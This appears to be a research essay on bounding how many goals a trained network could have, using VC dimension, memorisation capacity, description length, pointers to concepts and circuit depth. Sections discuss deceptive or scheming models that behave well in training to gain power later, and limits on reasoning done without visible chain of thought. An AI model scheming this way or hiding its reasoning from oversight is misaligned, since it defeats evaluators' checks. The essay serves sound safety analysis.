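Doubling the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same roughly doubles the limit on the VC dimension. The extra layers help because one very precise parameter can store the answers to many questions. For example, the binary number 0.1011 could store yes, no, yes, yes. Bartlett and colleagues build networks in which successive layers read off more of the digits, so a deeper network can use more of them.

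For the 60-layer network with a billion parameters, the theorem's explicit formula gives an upper bound of just under 10^12 on the VC dimension. Simple counting gives a tighter bound. At 16 bits per parameter, there are at most 2^(16 billion) different networks, which can't produce more than 2^(16 billion) patterns, so the VC dimension can't exceed the storage limit of 16 billion. The theorem's bound is about 60 times larger, but it would still limit the number of behaviours if the parameters had unlimited precision.

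Similar results exist for transformers. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, find that the VC dimension can grow as fast as L W log(TW) but no faster, where T is the length of the input in tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). Because T is inside the logarithm, increasing the input from a thousand tokens to a million raises the limit by only about a quarter for a model with a billion parameters.

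Their proof uses simplified attention, in which each head attends only to the best-matching positions. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the softmax attention of ordinary transformers, which spreads over many positions. Its upper limit grows with the fourth power of the input length, while its best lower limit grows linearly, so the true rate could be anywhere in between.

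In practice, the number of questions is usually the tighter limit. A test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions sorts all possible networks into at most 2^10,000 groups, however many parameters they have. But networks in the same group can behave differently on any question that wasn't in the test.

### How much training can store

Training may reach only a small fraction of the possible networks. One way to test this is to measure capacity, the number of bits of arbitrary data that a network can be trained to store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 options. Each string therefore contained 704 bits (11 per token), with no pattern for the models to learn.

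Morris and colleagues measured storage by compression. A model that gives a string probability p can encode it in about −log2 p bits. If a trained model encodes a 704-bit string in only 104 bits, it has stored 600 bits of information about that string. As the researchers added training data, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying this figure to a model with a billion parameters is an extrapolation. It would give about 3.6 billion bits, a little under a quarter of the space the parameters take up.

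The measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a lower limit on the number of functions, so it can't replace the 16 bits in the storage limit, which is an upper limit. If training can store any of 2^k files in a network, and we can recover the file from the network's outputs, then there must be at least 2^k different functions. For a billion parameters, the number of functions should be between 2^(3.6 billion) and 2^(16 billion). Merging networks with identical behaviour can't bring the count below the lower limit, whatever method is used.

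Other studies report fewer bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details, and estimated that their models learned about 2 bits of this information per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers to memorise random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

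In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original network unchanged. On a small language model, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training all of the model's own parameters instead resulted in 3.95 bits per parameter.

Comparisons within these studies show how much the result depends on the details of training.

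| Study | Comparison | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Each fact appears 100 or 1,000 times | 1 or 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Parameters rounded to 4 or 8 bits after training | 0.7 or 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Training with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers | 3.51 or 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Training the whole model for 16,000 or 256,000 steps | 3.04 or 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Similar-sized adapters on attention or feed-forward layers | 2.03 or 3.06 |
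| Tan and colleagues | Adapter on an untrained network, with the scale of its outputs fixed or adjustable | 0.71 or 3.23 |

The adapter seemed to store very little on an untrained network, mainly because the network couldn't assign a high probability to any token. Adding one adjustable number fixed this. An adapter on a trained network has a different handicap, because it must undo the network's learned bias toward ordinary text before it can predict random strings.

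Several things could explain Song and Ye's low figure. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each training example had a single label worth less than 7 bits. Song and Ye also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters. Both make memorising harder. They didn't measure how much each factor mattered, and they warn that their figure isn't an upper limit for the architecture. In Allen-Zhu and Li's study, the models also had to learn the varied sentences that contained the facts, which may account for part of the gap between 2 and 3.6.

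### From stored bits to goals

Two networks could both pursue the coin but have memorised different phone books. They would count as different functions even though they have the same goal. So even if there are 2^(3.6 billion) functions, there might be far fewer goals, and we can't infer how many from the capacity to memorise random strings.

If we knew which parameters serve goals, we could count only those. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) conceptually divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning, and those for language. The paper has no separate category for goals and doesn't measure the size of any category. If one parameter in a thousand served goals, a billion-parameter network would have 16 million bits for them, and identifying one goal could still take six months at one perfect test per second.

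There may be no clean division between a network's goal and its knowledge, because a goal can use stored facts. Earlier we considered an agent that gets the coin in every level except one. If a billion-parameter agent could memorise 3.6 billion bits, it could store a list of more than 100 million exceptions, each identified by a 32-bit level number. We could count that list as part of the goal or as knowledge. At the other extreme, a goal might use a concept that the network needs anyway, and pointing to that concept could take very few bits.

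Adapters allow a smaller count if we already trust the original network. One adapter that Tan and colleagues tested has about 550,000 parameters at 32 bits each, so it can change the network in at most 2^(17.6 million) ways. That is far fewer than 2^(16 billion), but still far too many to test. The limit also covers only what the adapter adds, and a small change could be enough to activate a goal that the original network already represented.

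Ordinary training may use very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues also trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to do three-digit addition. Training on correct answers stored only about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 examples, and a reinforcement learning method stored about 57. We can't treat these figures as limits on a goal, because the measurement is designed to exclude anything that also helps with new examples, and a goal the adapter learned would probably help with them.

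### Goals that come from outside the parameters

A language model can also get a goal from its prompt, the text it receives as input. We can ask the same model to find the cheapest flight or the fastest one without changing any parameters. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible prompts of n tokens, so specifying one takes n log2 V bits. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that's about 16,600 bits.

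Dooley and colleagues hold a trained transformer fixed and treat part of its input as adjustable parameters. They ask how many yes-or-no questions about the rest of the input can be given every possible combination of answers by adjusting those parameters. When the input comes from a finite vocabulary of size V, this number is at most n log2 V, where n is the length of the whole input.

Adding 16,600 bits for the prompt to 16 billion for the parameters barely changes the total. The bigger problem is that even if we knew every parameter exactly, we still wouldn't know which of up to 2^16,600 prompts the model will receive, or which goal it will then pursue. For many purposes, it seems sensible to treat "do what the prompt asks" as a single goal. To eliminate the alternatives, we would then have to show that the model follows every kind of prompt in the same way, including kinds that the tests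 left out.

Prompts seem to store data poorly. When Tan and colleagues trained 190 artificial input vectors to make a model reproduce random strings, the vectors stored only 0.19 bits per parameter, or about 7,000 bits in total. That would still be enough to specify a goal if the model already has the concepts the goal requires. Morris and colleagues point to earlier work showing that people can get language models to output almost any string.

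Some systems also save notes and read them in later sessions. A gigabyte of notes contains 8 billion bits, half as many as the parameters in our example hold, and the notes can change long after training ends. An evaluator who tests such a system with an empty memory can't rule out a goal that a later note will introduce. To apply a limit based on parameters, the evaluator would have to fix the contents of the prompt and the memory, or restrict what anyone can write there and add those bits to the count.

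## The limit from description length

A network with a billion parameters could in principle store a goal that takes gigabytes to write down. But the rival goals discussed so far, such as "move right" or "get the coin in every level except level 7,412", take only a few words. Far fewer goals have short descriptions, and their maximum number is easy to calculate.

Suppose a description is a string of 0s and 1s in some fixed language, and each string describes at most one goal. There is one empty string, and there are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The number of strings with k bits or fewer is

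1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1,

so at most that many goals have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For 20 bits, the limit is 2,097,151 goals, and tests that halve the list each time would leave one after 21 rounds. For 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary text, it would take 1,001 rounds, or 17 minutes at one test per second.

Few strings of bits have descriptions much shorter than themselves. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard argument, which uses languages where a reader can tell where each description ends. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but such a language has at most 2^(n−c) descriptions of n − c bits or fewer, so at most one string in 2^c has a description that saves c bits or more. For example, at most one in 1,024 possible settings of a network's parameters has a description 10 or more bits shorter than a plain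 list of the parameter values. The claim that a trained network, or the goal it pursues, has a short description is therefore a strong one.

### The choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If we can write an interpreter for language B in 5,000 bits of language A, then any program in B becomes a program in A that is 5,000 bits longer.

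An extra 5,000 bits hardly matter for a file of a billion bits, but they matter a great deal for a goal of 20 bits. We could even design a language in which the single bit 0 means "turn everything into hydrogen" and "get the coin" takes a page. In any language, at most 2^(k+1) − 1 goals can be described in k bits or fewer, but which goals these are depends on the language. Eliminating every rival of 20 bits or fewer therefore eliminates only the rivals that are short in the chosen language.

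Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI models will fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. People often ignore the choice of language because it only adds a constant, but Carlsmith finds it unclear when such constants matter. He also doesn't want to assume that different measures of simplicity all track something objective just because they often agree, since the agreement could have many explanations.

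Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity. Rewriting simplicity is the length of the program we would get by rewriting what the network does in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is how few parameters the network uses to do it. The second measure seems more relevant to training, because training has to allocate parameters. It also doesn't require us to choose a programming language, because the network's architecture in effect serves as the language. But Carlsmith leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, which is hard when one parameter serves several purposes.

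### What we can and can't prove about length

Any description we find proves that the shortest one is at most that long. Proving that nothing shorter exists is much harder. We would have to run every shorter program to see whether it gives the same output, but some programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying them.

Gregory Chaitin proved that for any given formal system there is a length L such that the system can't prove, for any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, although nearly all long strings have shortest descriptions longer than that.

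This asymmetry limits which goals we can rule out. If we find a short code for a trained network, we know it belongs to a finite set of a certain size. But we can't prove that a rival goal is too complicated to belong to a similar set once the set allows descriptions of more than a few thousand bits. The first billion digits of π look random, for example, yet a short program prints them. We could deal with programs that never halt by stopping each one after a fixed time, but we would still have to run up to 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits.

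A finite count of possible networks can be useful even if nobody enumerates them. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) measure a network's length by compressing its parameters, replacing repeated strings of bits with one copy and the number of repetitions. They prove that the number of networks of length s or less grows at most exponentially with s, and that short programs in a simple language can be converted into short networks. One of their examples is a program that checks whether a number is prime.

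They then use probability to work out how many tests are needed. A candidate that gives the wrong answer on more than 1% of inputs has a chance of less than 0.99^n of passing n randomly chosen tests. There are fewer than 2^1001 candidates of 1,000 bits or fewer, so the chance that any candidate with this error rate passes every test is less than 2^1001 × 0.99^n, which drops below 1% at about 70,000 tests. With that many random tests, we can therefore be 99% confident of having eliminated every candidate that errs more than 1% of the time, without listing any of them.

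For prime numbers up to N, Chatterjee and Sudijono find that the shortest network that fits n examples has an error rate of at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Ordinary training may not find the shortest network, but the counting argument covers any network that is short enough. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. For example, tests on the original CoinRun levels would never rule out "reach the end of the level", and they probably wouldn't rule out the goal with an exception for level 7,412 either, because it would so rarely lead to an error.

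### Measuring the description length of a network

To apply a limit of this kind to a trained network, we need a code for it. The two-part code first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help. If L(M) is the number of bits needed for model M, the total is

L(M) − log2 P(data | M),

and we choose the model that makes this total smallest.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 levels has two doors, with a coin placed at random behind one of them, and an agent chooses the door with the coin in 990 levels. We want to tell someone who already has the levels which door the agent chose in each one. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. We can instead state the goal "get the coin", which might take 50 bits, and then list the ten failures. Giving the number of failures takes about 10 bits and identifying the levels takes 78, for a total of 138. A more elaborate goal that predicts all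 1,000 choices gives a shorter code only if we can state it in fewer than 138 bits.

For neural networks, the first part is the difficult one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) calls straightforward codes for the parameters highly inefficient. The variational code improves on them by treating each parameter as uncertain, which avoids using bits on digits that hardly matter. Another improvement is to round the parameters after training. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rounding methods need 4 bits per parameter or fewer, with little loss of performance. But the total still grows with the size of the network, even if the network learned almost nothing in training.

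The prequential code avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver both have the training images, the same untrained network and the same training program, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. If there are ten possible labels and the network gives each a probability of one tenth, this takes 3.3 bits. Both sides then train their networks on that label, and the sender encodes the next one using the updated predictions. Once the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, a label takes about 0.014 bits. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender.

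*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, applies this code to the labels of standard image collections. The labels for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of a plain list and a sixth of the length of the variational code. Those for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, took 45,300 bits, 27% of the length of a plain list and half the length of the variational code.

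These totals cover the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, we can subtract the bits the finished network would need to encode the same labels. The difference is called the prequential regret. If the finished MNIST network could encode the labels in 100 bits, the regret would be 4,000 bits.

### What the regret limits

Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the prequential code contains a description of the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make this precise. They prove that, for a training procedure without randomness,

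average regret ≥ H(θ | X),

where θ stands for the trained parameters and X for the training inputs. H is the entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify θ with the best possible code. If training involves random choices, the right-hand side becomes the amount of information that the parameters carry about the labels.

The proof requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as they would get from an observer who knew only the inputs, the final parameters and how the training works. This condition fails if the network fits the labels poorly. It can also fail if the network memorises so much that the observer could work out the labels from the parameters.

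Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold in typical training, because many sets of labels would lead to the same parameters, but they can't check it directly. Their expectation seems doubtful if "the same" means identical to the last digit, since changing one label usually changes the training updates. Random choices during training might obscure this difference.

The entropy in the theorem also measures something narrower than the length of a program for the network. The best possible code uses the true probability of each label for each image. If every image has only one possible label and training involves no randomness, only one network can result, so its description length in this code is zero, whether it learned the intended goal or a rival. The regret therefore limits how much the network could have varied with the labels, but not how many goals fit those labels.

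Yang and colleagues compared the regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, the batch size and other settings. Among the networks with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation was 0.92, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the parameters had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08.

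On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the correlations for 99 networks were also above 0.9. Three of the networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. All three had fitted their training data badly, with accuracy below 25%.

We should expect the regret to correlate strongly with the generalisation gap in these experiments even if it had nothing to do with description length. The prequential code measures the loss on images that the network hasn't trained on yet, and subtracting the final training loss gives something close to the generalisation gap. The experiments support using the regret to predict that gap, but they don't test the theorem's main condition.

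Finzi and colleagues explain why the regret isn't an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity either. It is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary. Suppose the shortest description of the labels and network together is 100 bits, and the shortest description of the labels given the network is 60, so the network accounts for 40. If our codes take 110 and 90 bits, the difference is only 20 bits, which is less than the network's 40.

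### A valid code for language models

Qiu and colleagues avoid this subtraction with a method they call requential coding, in which a teacher network trains on real data and a student network trains on text that the student generates.

At each step, the student generates numbered candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A rule based on the teacher's predictions selects one batch, so that the accepted batches look like samples from the teacher. The student trains on the accepted batch, and the code records only its number. Anyone with the untrained student, the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the process and get the same trained student. The more closely the two networks agree, the fewer bits each step takes.

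For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, the code came to nearly 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, a billion-parameter network would have a code of about a billion bits, compared with 16 billion for its stored parameters. The rate is also well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found similar models could store when trained on random strings.

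Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed a shorter code to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold.

Even so, a billion tests that each perfectly halved the remaining candidates would take 32 years at one per second. The code also describes the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher. If the teacher pursues its usual goal except in one rare situation, the student might lack that exception. We could then learn little from a short code for the student about the rival goal we were worried about.

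### Pointing to what the network already knows

All these codes describe the network's knowledge of facts and language as well as its goals. To measure the goals separately, we can use conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs one thing when given another as input. Here, the input would be everything the network represents about the world, and the output would be its goal. For example, if the network already has a concept of a coin, a program that outputs a goal about coins only has to identify that concept.

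Carlsmith makes two estimates that show how much difference this could make. The first is of how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Ten billion parameters divided among 10,000 concepts gives at most a million each. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative.

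The limit of a million parameters applies only to the average concept, since one concept could use more than its share and many concepts may depend on the same parameters. The limit also isn't much help in counting possible goals. A million parameters of 16 bits each take up 16 million bits, so if a goal needed its own copy of a concept, there could still be as many as 2^(16 million) possibilities.

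The second estimate assumes that the network already has the concepts and only needs to select one. Suppose it has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, or about a million billion. We can give each concept its own string of 50 bits, so the most efficient code averages at most 50 bits per concept. At one parameter per bit, selecting a typical concept would take at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

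Carlsmith uses these estimates to assess the argument that training will favour schemers, meaning models that behave well in training to gain power later. According to this argument, so many goals could motivate scheming that some are bound to be simpler than the intended goal. The estimates suggest that those goals would be only very slightly shorter to describe. Whether training favours simple goals at all is a separate question, which affects how much weight each candidate goal should have.

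The number of concepts, 2^50, is the useful one for eliminating possible goals. It is more than a thousand times the model's trillion parameters, so most of the concepts would presumably have to be combinations of simpler ones. We can therefore also count goals by building them from a smaller vocabulary.

Suppose there are 10,000 basic concepts and a goal uses five of them in a particular order, as in "bring A to B before C, using D, unless E". Choosing each concept takes about 13.3 bits, so choosing all five takes about 66 bits. If the order doesn't matter, about 60 bits are enough. Giving each of the five concepts one of 16 levels of importance adds 20 bits. The table compares these cases and leaves out the bits needed to choose the form of the sentence.

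| What the goal consists of | Bits | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000 concepts | 13.3 | 10,000 |
| One of 2^50 concepts | 50 | about 10^15 |
| Five of 10,000 concepts, in order | 66 | 10^20 |
| Five of 10,000 concepts, in any order, with 16 levels of importance each | 80 | about 10^24 |
| All 10,000 concepts, with 16 levels of importance each | 40,000 | about 10^12,041 |

### From a short pointer to a short list

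A goal can take few parameters to represent and still be one of a huge number of candidates. Increasing the description length from 50 bits to 66 adds only 16 parameters at Carlsmith's rate, but it multiplies the number of candidates by about 66,000. If each test can halve the list, this requires only 16 more tests, but even 2^50 candidates are far too many to eliminate one at a time.

The short list also depends on the network having a separate place for its goal, which Carlsmith calls a goal slot. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub 2022), Evan Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Different kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so Hubinger compares their complexity only by their objectives. Hubinger doesn't necessarily expect real models to be divided this way, but thinks conclusions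 drawn from this division will carry over to them.

In Hubinger's account, a model starts with rough proxies, such as a faulty detector for gold coins or a tendency to go right. As it learns more, its world model may come to represent what its designers want more accurately than the proxies do. Training can then improve performance by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that part of the world model.

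Hubinger thinks it could be hard for training to get this pointer right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it may follow a person instead. Similarly, a model might learn to do whatever a certain computer file specifies, whatever the person in a certain chair wants, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, wants. If Bob normally sits in that chair and writes the file, all three pointers fit the same training data. Each is short, and telling them apart requires situations in which Bob's wishes, the wishes of the person in the chair, and the contents of the file differ.

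Hubinger also argues that deceptive models have simpler objectives than aligned ones. An aligned model's objective must specify what its designers want, or at least how to find it, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out that it should behave well during training.

In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk objects that the deceptive model also has to represent what the designers want, because it has to act on their wishes during training. An aligned model could point to the same representation, so its objective might not need a longer description than the deceptive model's. Carlsmith similarly argues that the relevant quantity is the extra complexity of pursuing a concept the model already has. This seems right if the concept is stored somewhere in the parameters. If the network instead works out the concept anew each time, the objective may have nothing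 fixed to point to.

Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the pointer picture at all. In one version, concepts are stored in a numbered database, with "pleasure" at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at location 125,355. The first address takes about 4 bits and the second about 17. But Carlsmith sees no clear reason why a concept that takes more parameters to represent should be harder to point to. Carlsmith is also sceptical of the prediction that training would produce whichever goal had the shortest address. On that prediction, a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up pursuing hydrogen if "maximise hydrogen" had the shortest address.

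A real network might also use much longer addresses than the most efficient code requires. Suppose its goal slot holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Only 2^50 of the possible settings would be needed to point to the 2^50 concepts. The rest might point to blends of concepts, or to something we have no name for. The limit of 2^50 goals applies only if training can't leave the slot in one of those other settings.

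The pointer picture fails more completely if the network never replaces its proxies. Suppose an agent has 20 learned tendencies, such as "approach yellow objects" and "move right when the way is clear", and each can have one of eight strengths. Specifying the strengths takes 60 bits, about as many as a goal built from five concepts. But if the strengths can differ across 100 kinds of situation, specifying them takes 6,000 bits, and we would still have to describe the tendencies themselves. We might then learn nothing about the agent's strengths in one kind of situation by watching it in another.

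Carlsmith raises a related doubt about schemers. If their goal-directedness is "messy", they may need separate parameters for reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect. A schemer would then differ from an honest model in more than its goal slot.

Researchers could test the pointer picture on a particular network by finding the supposed slot and changing its contents. If the network then pursued the new target as skilfully as the old one in many kinds of situations, that would be good evidence that the slot holds its goal. If some of the old behaviour remained, part of what drives the network would be outside the slot, and a count of the slot's possible contents would leave it out.

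## The limit from computational depth

A goal can take few bits to store but a lot of computation to act on. "Press the button if the number on the screen is prime" is a short sentence, but checking a number with 1,000 digits takes a long calculation in which many steps depend on earlier ones. A network has to fit that calculation into a fixed number of layers, unless it can write down intermediate results.

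### One forward pass as a circuit

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in its input, and each layer updates all the lists at once, using the results of the layer below. A network with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of updating. A longer text adds more lists to each round, but the number of rounds stays the same.

Theorists compare a neural network to a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that any signal has to pass through, one after another, before the answer comes out. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with it. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

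*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that one forward pass fits inside TC0. The usual method is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then stack the layers. The circuits for attention use majority gates to average over many positions. The proofs allow the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, to about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the precision is fixed instead, the pass fits inside AC0, a weaker class that has no majority gates.

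TC0 circuits are shallow, but they can count, sort, multiply and divide. The class describes only what happens as inputs grow without limit, and for any fixed input length, a large enough shallow circuit can store every answer in a table. Membership in TC0 therefore doesn't quantify how much a particular network can do in one pass, so we need experiments to measure that.

### Tasks that seem to need more depth

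Suppose five boxes stand in a row and we get a list of swaps between neighbouring boxes. To find the final order, we could follow the swaps one at a time. We could also combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits can solve in this way, with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking the order of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 circuits could do it for lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists conjecture that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

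| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One forward pass stays inside TC0 if precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | Proved |
| At fixed precision, one pass can't tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s | Proved |
| Replacing a chain of thought with filler leaves a model no more accurate than a shallow circuit could be | Proved |
| Tracking five items through a list of any length lies outside TC0 | Rests on TC0 ≠ NC1 |
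| On a random list of rearrangements, a shallow circuit does hardly better than guessing | Rests on a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) relied on it. AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory that autumn, but not this one. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, separates two classes of algebraic problems. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which would include TC0 and NC1.

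A proof of the conjecture may be far off. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) show that one very hard problem on n-bit inputs needs circuits of size about n^2.5 if the circuits have just two layers of threshold gates, which are closely related to majority gates. This was the first improvement in a decade. Proving the conjecture would mean showing, for a much easier problem, that no fixed power of n is enough at any fixed depth.

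The conjecture could also turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the conclusions people drew from the hypothesis can remain true even though it is false. Similarly, the limit on networks could hold in practice even if TC0 equals NC1. Shallow circuits for tracking boxes would then exist, but they might be too large for any real network or too hard for training to find.

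### How a chain of thought adds depth

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the next forward pass starts from the result of the last one. A 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 60,000 layers in sequence, although with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, each token passes on only about 17 bits.

How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer stays inside TC0 if the chain's length grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the length can grow polynomially, transformers with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. No one has proved that any of these problems lies outside TC0, but hardly anyone expects TC0 to contain them all.

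In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of a given fixed depth and size can reach on it. They prove that if we replace a model's chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, no matter how the model was trained. This holds because writing the filler and running the final pass take a fixed number of shallow steps, so together they form a shallow circuit, which by definition can't exceed the ceiling.

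One experiment tested this with the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a sequence of these rearrangements and the answer is their combined effect, so a random guess is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step answered every question correctly, even for sequences of 128. When these written results were erased, their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

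He and colleagues also trained networks without a chain, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The first two figures fit a doubling with every added layer. We can't tell from the third whether the doubling continues, because the longest sequences had only 128 steps.

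Some of the failures had causes other than depth. Training can produce a network that does much less than its depth allows. One comparison task had a part that needs only counting and a part where order matters but which a shallow circuit can still solve. The networks learned the counting part and guessed the rest. In another experiment, models wrote down only some of the running results, and their accuracy stayed at chance even though networks of that size can combine many more steps in one pass.

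The results for larger models need similar care. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, answered 62% of questions with four rearrangements when it could use its full chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, no Qwen3 model that He and colleagues tested scored above 3% at any length. But the models did just as badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers, which a shallow circuit can do perfectly, so their depth can't explain that failure.

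On mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Four open models lost 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which left them at 13% to 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder contest, and 69 on the 2025 problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing it. The models evidently used what they had written. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a single pass could reach on these benchmarks, however, so the losses don't show that a single pass couldn't solve the problems. Models trained to reason in writing may simply not have learned to solve them without it.

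### Looking ahead within one pass

A fixed number of layers can still support a long search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, consider mazes in the form of junctions joined by one-way corridors. They show how to build a network with k layers, for any k of at least 3, that can tell which junctions lie within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six, 129 for ten and 131,073 for twenty.

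The distance grows this fast because the search runs in parallel. Suppose each junction has a list of every junction within four steps. Adding the lists of all the junctions on that list extends it to eight steps, and the next layer can double the distance again. This is consistent with the TC0 result because a given number of layers can still cover only a fixed distance, which a large enough maze will exceed.

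The network also has to be wide enough to hold the lists. Ma and Sojoudi's basic two-layer network uses four numbers per junction in each token's list, so a width of 2,048 would handle about 500 junctions. If deeper networks need at least that much width per junction, 12 layers would be enough to search the whole maze at this width. Width rather than depth would then limit this kind of search in most networks this wide.

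These results concern what a network could do if someone chose its parameters by hand. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training finds a search procedure, but their proof covers only two-layer networks trained on carefully chosen data. In that procedure, the network explores one path at a time, backs out of dead ends and writes each move in its chain of thought.

Searches that have to keep track of many unfinished branches may benefit less from parallel work. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that the deepest search tree one pass can handle is some multiple of the number of layers, and derive a minimum error rate for deeper trees. They trained 54 transformers on a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. Doubling the width without changing the number of layers changed the best accuracy by less than one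 percentage point. This agrees with their theory, but the depth limit is an assumption, and Ma and Sojoudi's construction shows that it can't apply to every kind of search.

### How much work models do without writing it down

Researchers have tried to find upper and lower bounds on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They also released a program that calculates an upper bound on this depth for any neural network.

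*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses such a program to compare two Google models at an input length of 256,000 tokens. For the ordinary language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the limit is 21,235 steps. DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text and revises it over several rounds. Its limit is 23,571 steps if people can understand the drafts and 608,016 if they can't. An evaluator who relies on depth therefore needs to know which intermediate results are readable, as well as how many layers the model has.

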